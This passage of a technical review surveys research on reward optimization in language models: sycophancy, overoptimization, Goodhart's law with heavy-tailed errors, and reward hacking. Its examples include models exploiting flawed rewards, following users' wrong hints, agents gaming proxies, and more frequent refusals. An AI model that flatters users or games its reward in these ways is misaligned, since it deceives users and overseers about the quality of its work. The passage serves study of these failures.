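When a reward model learns from human comparisons, its tilt towards agreement comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues show that if the standard model of preferences fits the raters' choices exactly, this tilt equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user. The log-odds of a probability q are ln[q / (1 − q)], which become extreme when q is close to 0 or 1. A few cases in which raters strongly prefer one kind of answer can therefore outweigh many in which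 they slightly prefer the other.

A prediction about whether optimization will increase or reduce a behaviour has to specify the method. Suppose that raters prefer 90% of agreeing answers to any correction in 60% of comparisons, and prefer the other 10%, which are absurd, in only 1%. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the learned reward is slightly higher for corrections on average, and light training would reduce sycophancy. Best-of-2 sampling from an evenly split base policy would instead increase sycophancy from 50% to 70%, because nine in ten agreeing answers outrank every correction.

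Real raters seem to somewhat favour answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data, used a language model to compare each pair on 23 features, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

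Strong optimization can magnify even a preference of that size. If people chose agreeing answers 56% of the time and the answers did not differ in any other way, agreeing answers would earn 0.24 points more reward. At β = 10, this difference would multiply the odds of agreement by 11.

### Tests on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues measured tilt using factual questions on which a user either suggested a wrong answer or asked whether the model was sure of its first answer. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses from a model told to support the user's view and 64 from the same model told to put accuracy first, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models of 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so greater size did not remove the tilt in this range.

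The best-of-N test described earlier divided prompts by this tilt. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts that tilted towards agreement and fell on the others. Best-of-N chose among a separate model's outputs, not the responses used to measure the tilt, which makes the successful prediction more convincing. It suggests that the tilt depends largely on the reward model and the prompt rather than on one generator's quirks.

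The measurement has two weaknesses. First, telling a model to support the user may also make it sound warmer, and the reward models may have scored the warmth higher. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for sentiment or length. Second, a sample of 64 responses estimates the mean score much better than the tail. If 1% of agreeing responses scored exceptionally high, 53% of such samples would contain none of them, yet those responses could decide the outcome under heavy pressure.

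In earlier experiments, Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. As they optimized harder, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also built a second scorer by adding a request for truthful answers to the same reward model's input conversation. Best-of-N sampling produced more truthful answers with this scorer than with the original.

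Preference training may be responsible for less sycophancy than many researchers have assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training on three benchmarks, for nine comparisons. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. These results are compatible with the covariance account, which allows a change in either direction, but they count against the simpler claim that optimizing for human approval generally makes models sycophantic. However, the study compares each model only before and after preference training, so it can't show how sycophancy varies with the amount of that training.

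The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not from preference training. Verifiable rewards are usually rewards for answers that a program can check. On a benchmark of agreement with users' opinions, the model OLMo 3 went from 81.8% to 93.5% after this final stage of training.

### When training falls short of the ideal

The derivation assumes that training can choose the best distribution for each prompt without affecting the others. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a behaviour that increases reward on some prompts can spread to prompts where it doesn't.

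In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) produced this effect in a small language model. They trained it on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. In all but one training condition, each question came with a user's hint, which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer matched the hint.

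They then tested each model on questions where the hint was always wrong, and measured how much changing the hint changed the answer. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. In the other conditions, the effect of the hint stayed near zero. Following the hint would have earned no reward on the test questions, so the formula, applied to those questions alone, would predict less hint-following. But the models had carried over a strategy that earned reward on the training questions. This seriously limits the formula's use for forecasting, and it also means that sycophancy can grow even when the reward is entirely accurate.

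A version of the covariance formula survives without the ideal optimum. Let ω be an output's probability after one training step divided by its probability before that step. Then

change in rate over the step = covariance of g and ω.

Biologists know this as the Price equation, which George Price derived in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. It holds for any training algorithm because it follows from the definition of ω. When Soubki and colleagues summed their estimates over 100 steps, the totals came within 0.033 of the measured changes in hint-following, on a scale where 1 means always copying the hint. The match would have been perfect with exact probabilities, so this result confirms that sampling can estimate the covariance well but doesn't test a theory about causes.

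The Price equation also can't be used to forecast, since calculating ω requires the policy that the step produced. Nor does it explain why a trait is correlated with success. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) points out that, in biology, the trait may cause the success, the success may cause the trait, or a third factor may cause both. In the hint experiment, training rewarded correct answers, and hint-following spread because it often produced them.

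### When the reward or its scale changes

The formula for π_β also assumes a fixed reward. If a developer repairs a faulty test halfway through a run, tampering with it may no longer earn reward, and the tilt can change sign at that step. A curve plotted over the whole run would then combine the effects of two rewards.

Even with a fixed scorer, the algorithm may rescale the reward as training goes on. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, scores each output relative to other outputs for the same prompt. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) proves that, with very large groups and one common safeguard removed, GRPO still reweights the reference policy exponentially. The exponent uses the standardized reward, which is the reward minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation, both computed under the current policy.

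On a pass-or-fail test, the standardized rewards for passing and failing are 2 points apart when half the outputs pass, and about 10 points apart when 1% or 99% pass. The same penalty setting therefore allows an exponent five times as large. Standardization doesn't change the direction of the tilt on any one prompt, but it makes the effective pressure vary between prompts and during training. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the algorithm's stable end points. As a policy concentrates on one output, the penalty for leaving the reference policy loses weight relative to the reward. A run could therefore move from the range where the mean reward matters most to the range where the tail matters most, without anyone changing a setting.

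### When exploration finds something new

Reweighting can't create a behaviour such as flattery if the base policy gives it zero probability, because zero times any weight is still zero. In practice, a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so whether training can amplify a behaviour depends on whether it ever samples that behaviour. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) notes, the model generates all of its own training data.

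Suppose one output in a million contains an exploit worth 10 points more than any other output. At β = 2, the ideal policy would use the exploit in more than 99% of outputs. But a real run that sampled 256 outputs at each of 400 steps would have only about a 10% chance of encountering it, if its probability stayed the same. The formula would therefore greatly overestimate how often the exploit appears in most runs, though it would be approximately right for a few.

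Evidence from mathematics and reasoning tasks suggests that current training mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The models lost a previously found correct solution on more questions than they gained a new one, though they did gain some. These counts depend on how many times the researchers sampled each question, so a "new" solution may have existed before training at a rate too low to detect. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found that training made models less likely to start alternative solutions but did not damage their ability to finish them. When the researchers inserted the opening of such a solution into a model's own failed attempts, the model completed 17.6% of those attempts correctly. The paper did not test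 undesirable behaviours, but if the same is true of them, a model may still be capable of a behaviour that training has made rare.

A new form of a behaviour can also reverse the trend in that behaviour's rate. Without the charming 5%, all flattery in the earlier example would earn 0, and the flattery rate at β = 2 would be 12% instead of 95%. If the model began producing charming flattery partway through training, a falling flattery rate would start to rise. A reward tilt measured beforehand would not predict the rise, because none of the measured outputs would have contained the new form.

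### Rewarding good behaviour

If the sign of the covariance determines the outcome, the same training methods should reduce undesirable behaviour when the opposite behaviour earns more reward. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested this on a large scale in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote descriptions of fifteen beneficial traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model turned these into realistic conversations, each with criteria for grading the response, in twelve domains such as health, law and engineering. The researchers then replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of compute.

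The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, health advice and other subjects. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. On the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, the average improvement was 3.6 points.

The improvements also spread beyond the subjects used in training. In another run, the beneficial 5% consisted only of health conversations, yet the model's score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Good behaviour can apparently carry over between prompts, as hint-following did. However, in a different evaluation of impossible coding tasks, the model trained across all domains misbehaved almost as often as the comparison model (49.7% and 47.3%).

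Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a third model to separate the effect of the reward from that of the training data. It was trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the beneficial traits. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The three models had similar amounts of reinforcement learning, so the difference came from what they were rewarded for. This is strong evidence that optimization pressure does not by itself cause misbehaviour.

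Some of the trait-trained model's gain came from refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. Among prompts that both models answered, it still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. However, on those prompts, the models scored practically the same (0.551 and 0.549) on the evaluation of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of other goals, and the trait-trained model did very slightly worse on the evaluation of deception in written reasoning. Most of the apparent improvement on these two behaviours may come from refusals.

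Reinforcement learning may also make good behaviour harder to remove. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one trained for beneficial traits with reinforcement learning and one that had received no reinforcement learning. A general misalignment score fell by 0.08 for the first model and by 0.36 for the second. They acknowledge that, because only the first model had received reinforcement learning, the difference could come from the beneficial traits or from heavy optimization of any kind.

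The main results compare two trained models at the end of training, so they show that the reward matters but provide much less evidence about the effect of the amount of optimization pressure. Equal compute doesn't guarantee equal KL divergence, and one model can behave better than the other even if both got worse during training. The experiment tested only one share of beneficial data, 5%. Its graders are also proxies. They may score honest answers higher on average but give their highest scores to a few answers that only look honest. If so, much heavier pressure could reverse the gains, as it did in the flattery example.

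## Why quality can rise and then fall

Overoptimization is the range of pressure in which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. The simplest model of it treats an output's proxy reward as its quality plus an error:

proxy = quality + error.

An output can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, so selecting the highest scores selects for both quality and scoring error. Whether quality keeps improving depends on which is the more likely cause of a very high score.

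### Normally distributed errors

Suppose that quality and error are independent and that both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues prove that expected quality is then a fixed fraction of the proxy score, with both measured from their averages:

expected quality = proxy score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

If quality and error have equal variance, an output that scores 4 points above average is, on average, 2 points better in quality. If error has three times the variance of quality, the output is only 1 point better on average. The proxy score rises more than quality does, but expected quality never falls. The gains shrink as the number of samples grows. When both variances are 1, picking the best of 16 outputs raises expected quality by 1.25 points, and picking the best of 1,000 raises it by 2.29.

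Among the selected outputs, the correlation between proxy and quality falls as selection becomes stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that it approaches zero, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call this case benign because quality keeps rising even as the proxy becomes less informative.

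Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow quality and error to be correlated. If quality has variance a, error has variance b and their covariance is c, the fraction becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This can be negative when error varies more than quality and error tends to be largest for bad outputs. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, expected quality falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of proxy score. But in a jointly normal model, expected quality is still a straight-line function of the proxy score, so it can't rise and then fall.

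### The tail of the error

Quality rises and then falls only with a different kind of error, distinguished by its upper tail, which describes how quickly very large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, and Laplace errors, whose tail probability falls exponentially, are on the border.

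Suppose half of all outputs are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. The table gives the share of good outputs at a given proxy score for three error distributions: normal with standard deviation 1, Laplace with scale 1, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed.

| Proxy score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
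| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |

A bad output needs an error one point larger to reach the same score as a good one. Under a normal distribution, the extra point makes an error increasingly rare as scores rise, so the highest scores come almost entirely from good outputs. Under a Laplace distribution, the extra point always makes an error 2.7 times rarer, so the share of good outputs stays constant. Under the t distribution, an error of 10 is not much rarer than an error of 9, so being good gives almost no advantage at very high scores.

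*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for best-of-N, assuming that quality has an upper limit and is independent of the error. As N grows, quality approaches its maximum with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and returns to the base policy's average with heavy-tailed errors. With heavy-tailed errors, any improvement in quality at a moderate N must therefore disappear as N grows further.

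El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot how quality changes as selection gets stricter, assuming that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the proxy's error follows a power law. Quality rises, then drops sharply to the level it would have with no selection. Even a very high correlation between proxy and quality gives little protection in this setting. By their rough rule, a correlation of 0.99 makes it risky to select more strictly than the top 14% of candidates, and selecting the top 1% safely would need a correlation of 0.99995.

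Quality can also change direction more than once. In numerical calculations with log-normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that quality rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level. They are cautious about the calculation. The second rise can't last, because the log-normal distribution is one of the heavy-tailed cases in which Gui and colleagues prove that quality returns to the average.

### Why a KL limit may not help

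Developers often limit the KL divergence from the base policy, hoping to keep the policy where the scorer is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail when the scorer's error is heavy-tailed. For any KL limit, however small, some policies within it have an arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no better than the base policy.

Their proof moves a little probability onto outputs with enormous errors. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, so that one output in a billion has an error above 1,000. Raising the share of such outputs to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Errors above 100,000 are a million times rarer, but raising their share to one output in 10,000 adds the same 10 points with a KL divergence of just 0.002 nats. A KL limit restricts how common a rare kind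 of output can become, but not how much reward it receives.

Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty instead raises quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit.

Heavy tails make this failure possible, but training may not lead to it. Kwa and colleagues note that the bad policies are only one family among many that earn a high reward. To reach them, training would also have to sample their high-reward outputs, and a run has practically no chance of sampling one that appears once in 10¹⁵ attempts. They add that a light-tailed or bounded reward prevents the problem, although cutting off extreme rewards creates its own errors when extreme outcomes matter, as in stock trading.

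*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, while Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm after averaging the ratio, which makes it much more sensitive to a few outputs whose probability has grown enormously. In the earlier example, where the KL divergence was 0.002 nats, the Rényi divergence is 16.1 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the growth in reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed rewards whose tails are somewhat lighter than power laws.

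For the same class of tails, they show that best-of-N increases reward only slowly. Best-of-N can't make any output more than N times as likely, so with 16 candidates it will almost never select a one-in-a-billion error. Quality can still return to the base level as N becomes very large.

### Errors that depend on quality

The reward models in use may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to random text and to text from a chat model. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, though one for random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. If a policy produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time, it would be about 13 nats from the base policy but gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

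If those errors were also independent of quality, more optimization would keep improving quality, but experiments find that quality can fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are related, although they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the open ones.

In one example, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the scorer's errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. The scores are exactly right for outputs more than one point above or below average quality, but the errors for all other outputs have a variance of 4. Very high scores therefore go mostly to overrated mediocre outputs, and as selection becomes stricter, the expected quality of the selected outputs falls back to the average.

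Selecting for high scores can be worse than not selecting at all if the scorer is least reliable on bad outputs. In the earlier example with good and bad outputs, suppose the scorer's error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for good outputs and 1 for bad ones. Of the outputs that score 1, 77% are good. This share peaks at 80% at a score of 1.33, then falls to 6% at a score of 3. Gui and colleagues prove that, with normal errors, the highest scores eventually come from whichever quality level has the largest error variance.

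When the error is heavy-tailed and depends on quality, stronger optimization can reduce expected quality without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens even though the error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality, because its tail is thicker for worse outputs. Heavier tails are not always worse, however. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, quality falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

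El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy's correlation with the real goal was 0.8. Yet the version with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on the real goal, while the best version scored 56,539. This toy model is meant as an illustration, but it shows that even when a proxy correlates strongly with the real goal overall, the version with the highest proxy score can fall far short of the best one.

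### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Gao and colleagues made the foundational measurements of overoptimization in language models. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

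One formula fitted the gold reward for best-of-N, and another fitted it for reinforcement learning. Both are functions of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Their constants, a and b, differ between the two methods and between reward models. Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives the value of d at which the gold reward peaks.

| Method | Gain in gold reward | Peak | Gain at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone |
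|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | d(a − b·d) | d = a/(2b) | a²/(4b) | 4 times the KL at the peak |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b·ln d) | d = e^(a/b − 1) | b·e^(a/b − 1) | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

For example, if quality under best-of-N peaked at N = 19 (2 nats by the usual formula), the whole gain would be gone at 8 nats, or about 8,000 candidates. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for the very start of training.

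Larger proxies had a smaller b, and under reinforcement learning the same value of a fitted proxies of every size. The KL at which quality peaks under reinforcement learning is very sensitive to b. If a is three times b, reducing b by 10% nearly doubles it. For best-of-N, the same reduction raises it by only 23%. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

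Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in gold reward to ordinary noise in the proxy, as in the normal model. They attribute the eventual fall mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores. Optimization then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps, but the score keeps rising. The error depends on the kind of output, which fits Kwa and colleagues' explanation.

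The curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the proxy selected "A sponge". With 100 candidates, it selected a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. With 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored above the sponge.

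The KL penalty only worked like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two scores was wider. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. Together with the proofs about heavy tails, this result weakens the case for using a KL penalty to correct for a flawed reward.

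Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. If a developer trains a new reward model at k evenly spaced points, the fitted formula predicts an additional gold reward of b·d·ln k. This assumes that a and b stay the same for each reward model and that the distances d add up. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference methods skip the reward model and train the policy on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether these methods avoid overoptimization. They trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven strengths of KL restraint.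 They then measured how often GPT-4 judged each model's summaries better than ones written by people.

Quality rose and then fell with all three methods. Runs with weak restraint peaked after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as KL continued to grow. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic function of d, the shape they had found for best-of-N, so the data don't show which formula is right. The rise and fall remained after a correction for answer length, so the models were not exploiting length alone.

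The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO did so only slightly or not at all. Gao and colleagues found that policy size had almost no effect on overoptimization. These results may be compatible, because in direct preference methods the policy also serves as the reward model, and Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models were more robust.

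Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that very different policies can fit the same comparisons. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. A policy that divides its outputs equally between these two answers fits the data perfectly, but so does a policy that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has rated.

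### Predicting the peak

Researchers disagree about whether a developer can predict the peak. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that it is impossible because nobody can write down the real goal of a general-purpose AI system as a formula, so nobody can know the tail of the error. They add that the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy ignores, which makes a harmful fall in quality a plausible default. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

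One of Gui and colleagues' results supports the first part of this argument. Best-of-N depends mostly on the top 1/N of the proxy's ranking. At N = 64, for example, about half of the selected outputs come from the top 1%. A defect confined to the top 0.01% has little effect until N reaches several thousand, so a test with a few hundred candidates would miss it. More generally, a test can't show that quality will keep rising at values of N larger than those tested.

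Experience with a particular scorer can still help predict the effect of further optimization. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula using at most 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward at up to 60,000. However, they had a gold model to check against, which developers usually lack, and one successful extrapolation doesn't guarantee the next.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that a harmful fall is the default. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on public sets of answers to mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following tasks. Quality rarely fell, and only on coding tasks. However, the sets had only 32 answers per prompt, so they provide little evidence about strong selection.

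Gui and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers per mathematics problem and found one clear fall in accuracy, which occurred when they removed the question from the reward model's input. The share of correct answers peaked at N = 4 answers per problem and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. When they masked the question but kept the structure of the conversation, the drop was less than 1 point and not statistically significant. Formatting can therefore affect whether a reward model fails among the answers it ranks highest.

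### How much optimization the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization, but Gao and colleagues did not find a simple law for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

More optimization can improve quality until K reaches about ln M. Beyond that point, the comparisons don't contain enough information to choose better outputs.

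The law comes from a simplified model in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random share p of all responses relevant. The proof of the upper bound on the gain has two parts, one for the KL budget and one for the data.

The base policy chooses independently of the rewards, so the rewards of its choices follow the normal distribution. By a standard inequality, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the base policy can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Doubling this limit therefore requires four times the KL divergence.

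The amount of data separately limits how much the reward can improve. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data provide no evidence that any other response is better than average. If a fraction p of the comparisons is relevant to a given prompt, they include at most about 2pM different responses. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest reward among these responses is on average at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean, so no method of using the data can raise the average reward by more than that.

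To show that the limit is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives their full ranking. The policy then draws a random group of about e^K relevant responses and picks the best. When M and K are large, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit. The same law holds when the preference labels are noisy, but only if there are enough comparisons for the noise to average out.

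The law describes what good use of the data can achieve, and it predicts no fall in quality. In the proof, a response's proxy score is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing this proxy can't reduce expected quality, because the proxy and gold rewards are equal on average under any policy that relies only on those comparisons. Optimizing a real reward model lowers quality when the model scores some outputs higher than its data justify.

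To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then tried values of N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts, each with 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest average gold reward for each M.

A straight line in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks without label noise, and about 95% to 96% when noise changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy with best-of-N and no noise, growth proportional to √M explained only 80%, and growth proportional to M only 57%. But ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M) (99.0% compared with 99.2%). Without noise, tests favoured √(ln M) for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. The experiment is strong evidence that returns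 to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

Under the simple law, increasing the data tenfold, from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million, would raise the attainable gain by about 9%, since √(ln 3,000,000 / ln 300,000) = √(14.91/12.61) ≈ 1.09. This assumes that the KL budget isn't the tighter limit. If the gain grew with ln M instead of √(ln M), the increase would be 18%. The share p also matters. If only one response in 200 were relevant to a given prompt, the full formula would give an increase of about 13%.

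The law is less reliable for calculating a KL budget in nats. If every response were relevant, about 1,500 comparisons would be enough to support the 8 nats of best-of-8,192, and more data should have made little difference. But in the experiment, gains kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons. Either most comparisons are irrelevant to any given prompt, or real reward models learn much less from their data than the ideal one does.

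### From gold reward to particular behaviours

In most of these experiments, a model stands in for human judgement. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that reward models resemble one another, so a proxy may match a gold model more closely than it would match people. The riddle shows how a gold model can differ from people, since few people would prefer the answer "potholes" to "a sponge". Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their law with human preferences or by training a policy. The gold rewards they examined were not normally distributed, but the law still fitted.

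A fall in gold reward doesn't necessarily mean that sycophancy, fabrication or any other particular behaviour has become more common. Flattery could become more common even while average quality is rising, if other improvements outweigh it.

Under best-of-N, expected quality depends on the average quality of outputs at each rank in the proxy's ordering, and the rate of a behaviour depends on the share of outputs at each rank that show it. Gui and colleagues prove that, as N grows, expected quality can't change direction more times than average quality does from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The same proof applies to the rate of a behaviour, with the share of outputs that show it in place of average quality. Quality and sycophancy can therefore turn at different values of N, so sycophancy may be rising or falling at N = 64 even if the gold score peaks there.

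## Sudden onset during training

Some undesirable behaviours seem to appear all at once, after a long stretch in which more optimization pressure made no visible difference. The behaviour may jump between two neighbouring levels of pressure, rise steeply but smoothly, or rise gradually and only look abrupt because of how researchers measure it. This matters in practice because a smooth rise, unlike a jump, gives researchers some warning.

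### Abrupt changes in larger agents

The best-known early evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four settings: road traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. For each reward, they varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the networks grew, true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five (three in traffic and one in the epidemic), it dropped sharply at a certain network size, while proxy reward jumped. Pan and colleagues called these drops phase transitions, a physics term for changes such as freezing.

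One transition occurred when an agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway didn't slow down, but it left the stopped car's passengers stuck. In the epidemic task, the proxy ignored the political cost of restrictions, and the larger agents imposed them earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection.

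Each point on these curves is a separate agent at the end of its training, so the transitions are thresholds in network size and don't show a behaviour appearing suddenly during a run. Pan and colleagues varied training length only in Riverraid, where true reward rose and then fell, and they report no phase transition there.

A jump between network sizes can happen when two strategies compete and nothing between them works well. Suppose that merging always earns a proxy reward of 10, while the reward for stopping increases smoothly with network size from 9 to 11. An agent that always uses the higher-reward strategy switches completely when the reward for stopping passes 10. The switch is smooth if the agent is instead optimized with strength β, as in the earlier reweighting formula. If its base policy uses both strategies equally often, the frequency of stopping rises over this range from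 27% to 73% at β = 1, and from 0.005% to 99.995% at β = 10. Only unlimited optimization produces a true discontinuity, but an experiment with only a few network sizes couldn't distinguish that discontinuity from the curve at β = 10.

### When the measure creates the jump

Researchers have similarly debated emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that these jumps might result from all-or-nothing measures such as exact-match accuracy. On smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct word, the improvement was gradual. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalizes this argument. If a model succeeds when an underlying score Z exceeds a cutoff τ, its success rate is the probability that Z > τ, which can climb sharply while the distribution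 of Z shifts steadily.

Misbehaviour can seem to appear suddenly even when the model changes gradually. Suppose a hack requires ten correct actions in a row, and training steadily improves the chance of getting each one right. The hack then succeeds in 0.1% of attempts when each action has a 50% chance, 3% at 70%, 11% at 80%, 35% at 90% and 60% at 95%. A detector that counts only completed hacks would find almost none during the first half of this improvement, but counting partial attempts would reveal it from the start. The rise in completed hacks is still real, and completed hacks do the damage.

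A smoother measure doesn't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two large multiple-choice exams using accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve noticeably only once the model's pre-training loss, its error at predicting text, fell below a certain level.

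Averaging over runs can also hide a jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some discontinuities remain as a split between seeds, where some runs at a given scale have an ability and others lack it. If the share of runs with the ability goes from 10% to 40% to 80% as models grow, the average rises gradually even though almost every run either has the ability or lacks it. With only one run per size, the ability would seem to appear abruptly, at a size that depends partly on chance. Both works concern abilities, and neither tested whether misbehaviour under reward optimization follows the same pattern.

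### How steady learning produces a steep rise

A behaviour can also spread quickly without any help from the measure. Let h be the share of outputs that hack. In the simplest model of its growth,

change in h per step = r · h · (1 − h),

where r is a constant growth rate. Growth is slow at first because there are few hacks to reinforce, and slow at the end because there are few other outputs left to replace. The solution is the S-shaped logistic curve. The log-odds of hacking, ln[h / (1 − h)], increase by r at every step, so a run that starts from a share h₀ reaches half after

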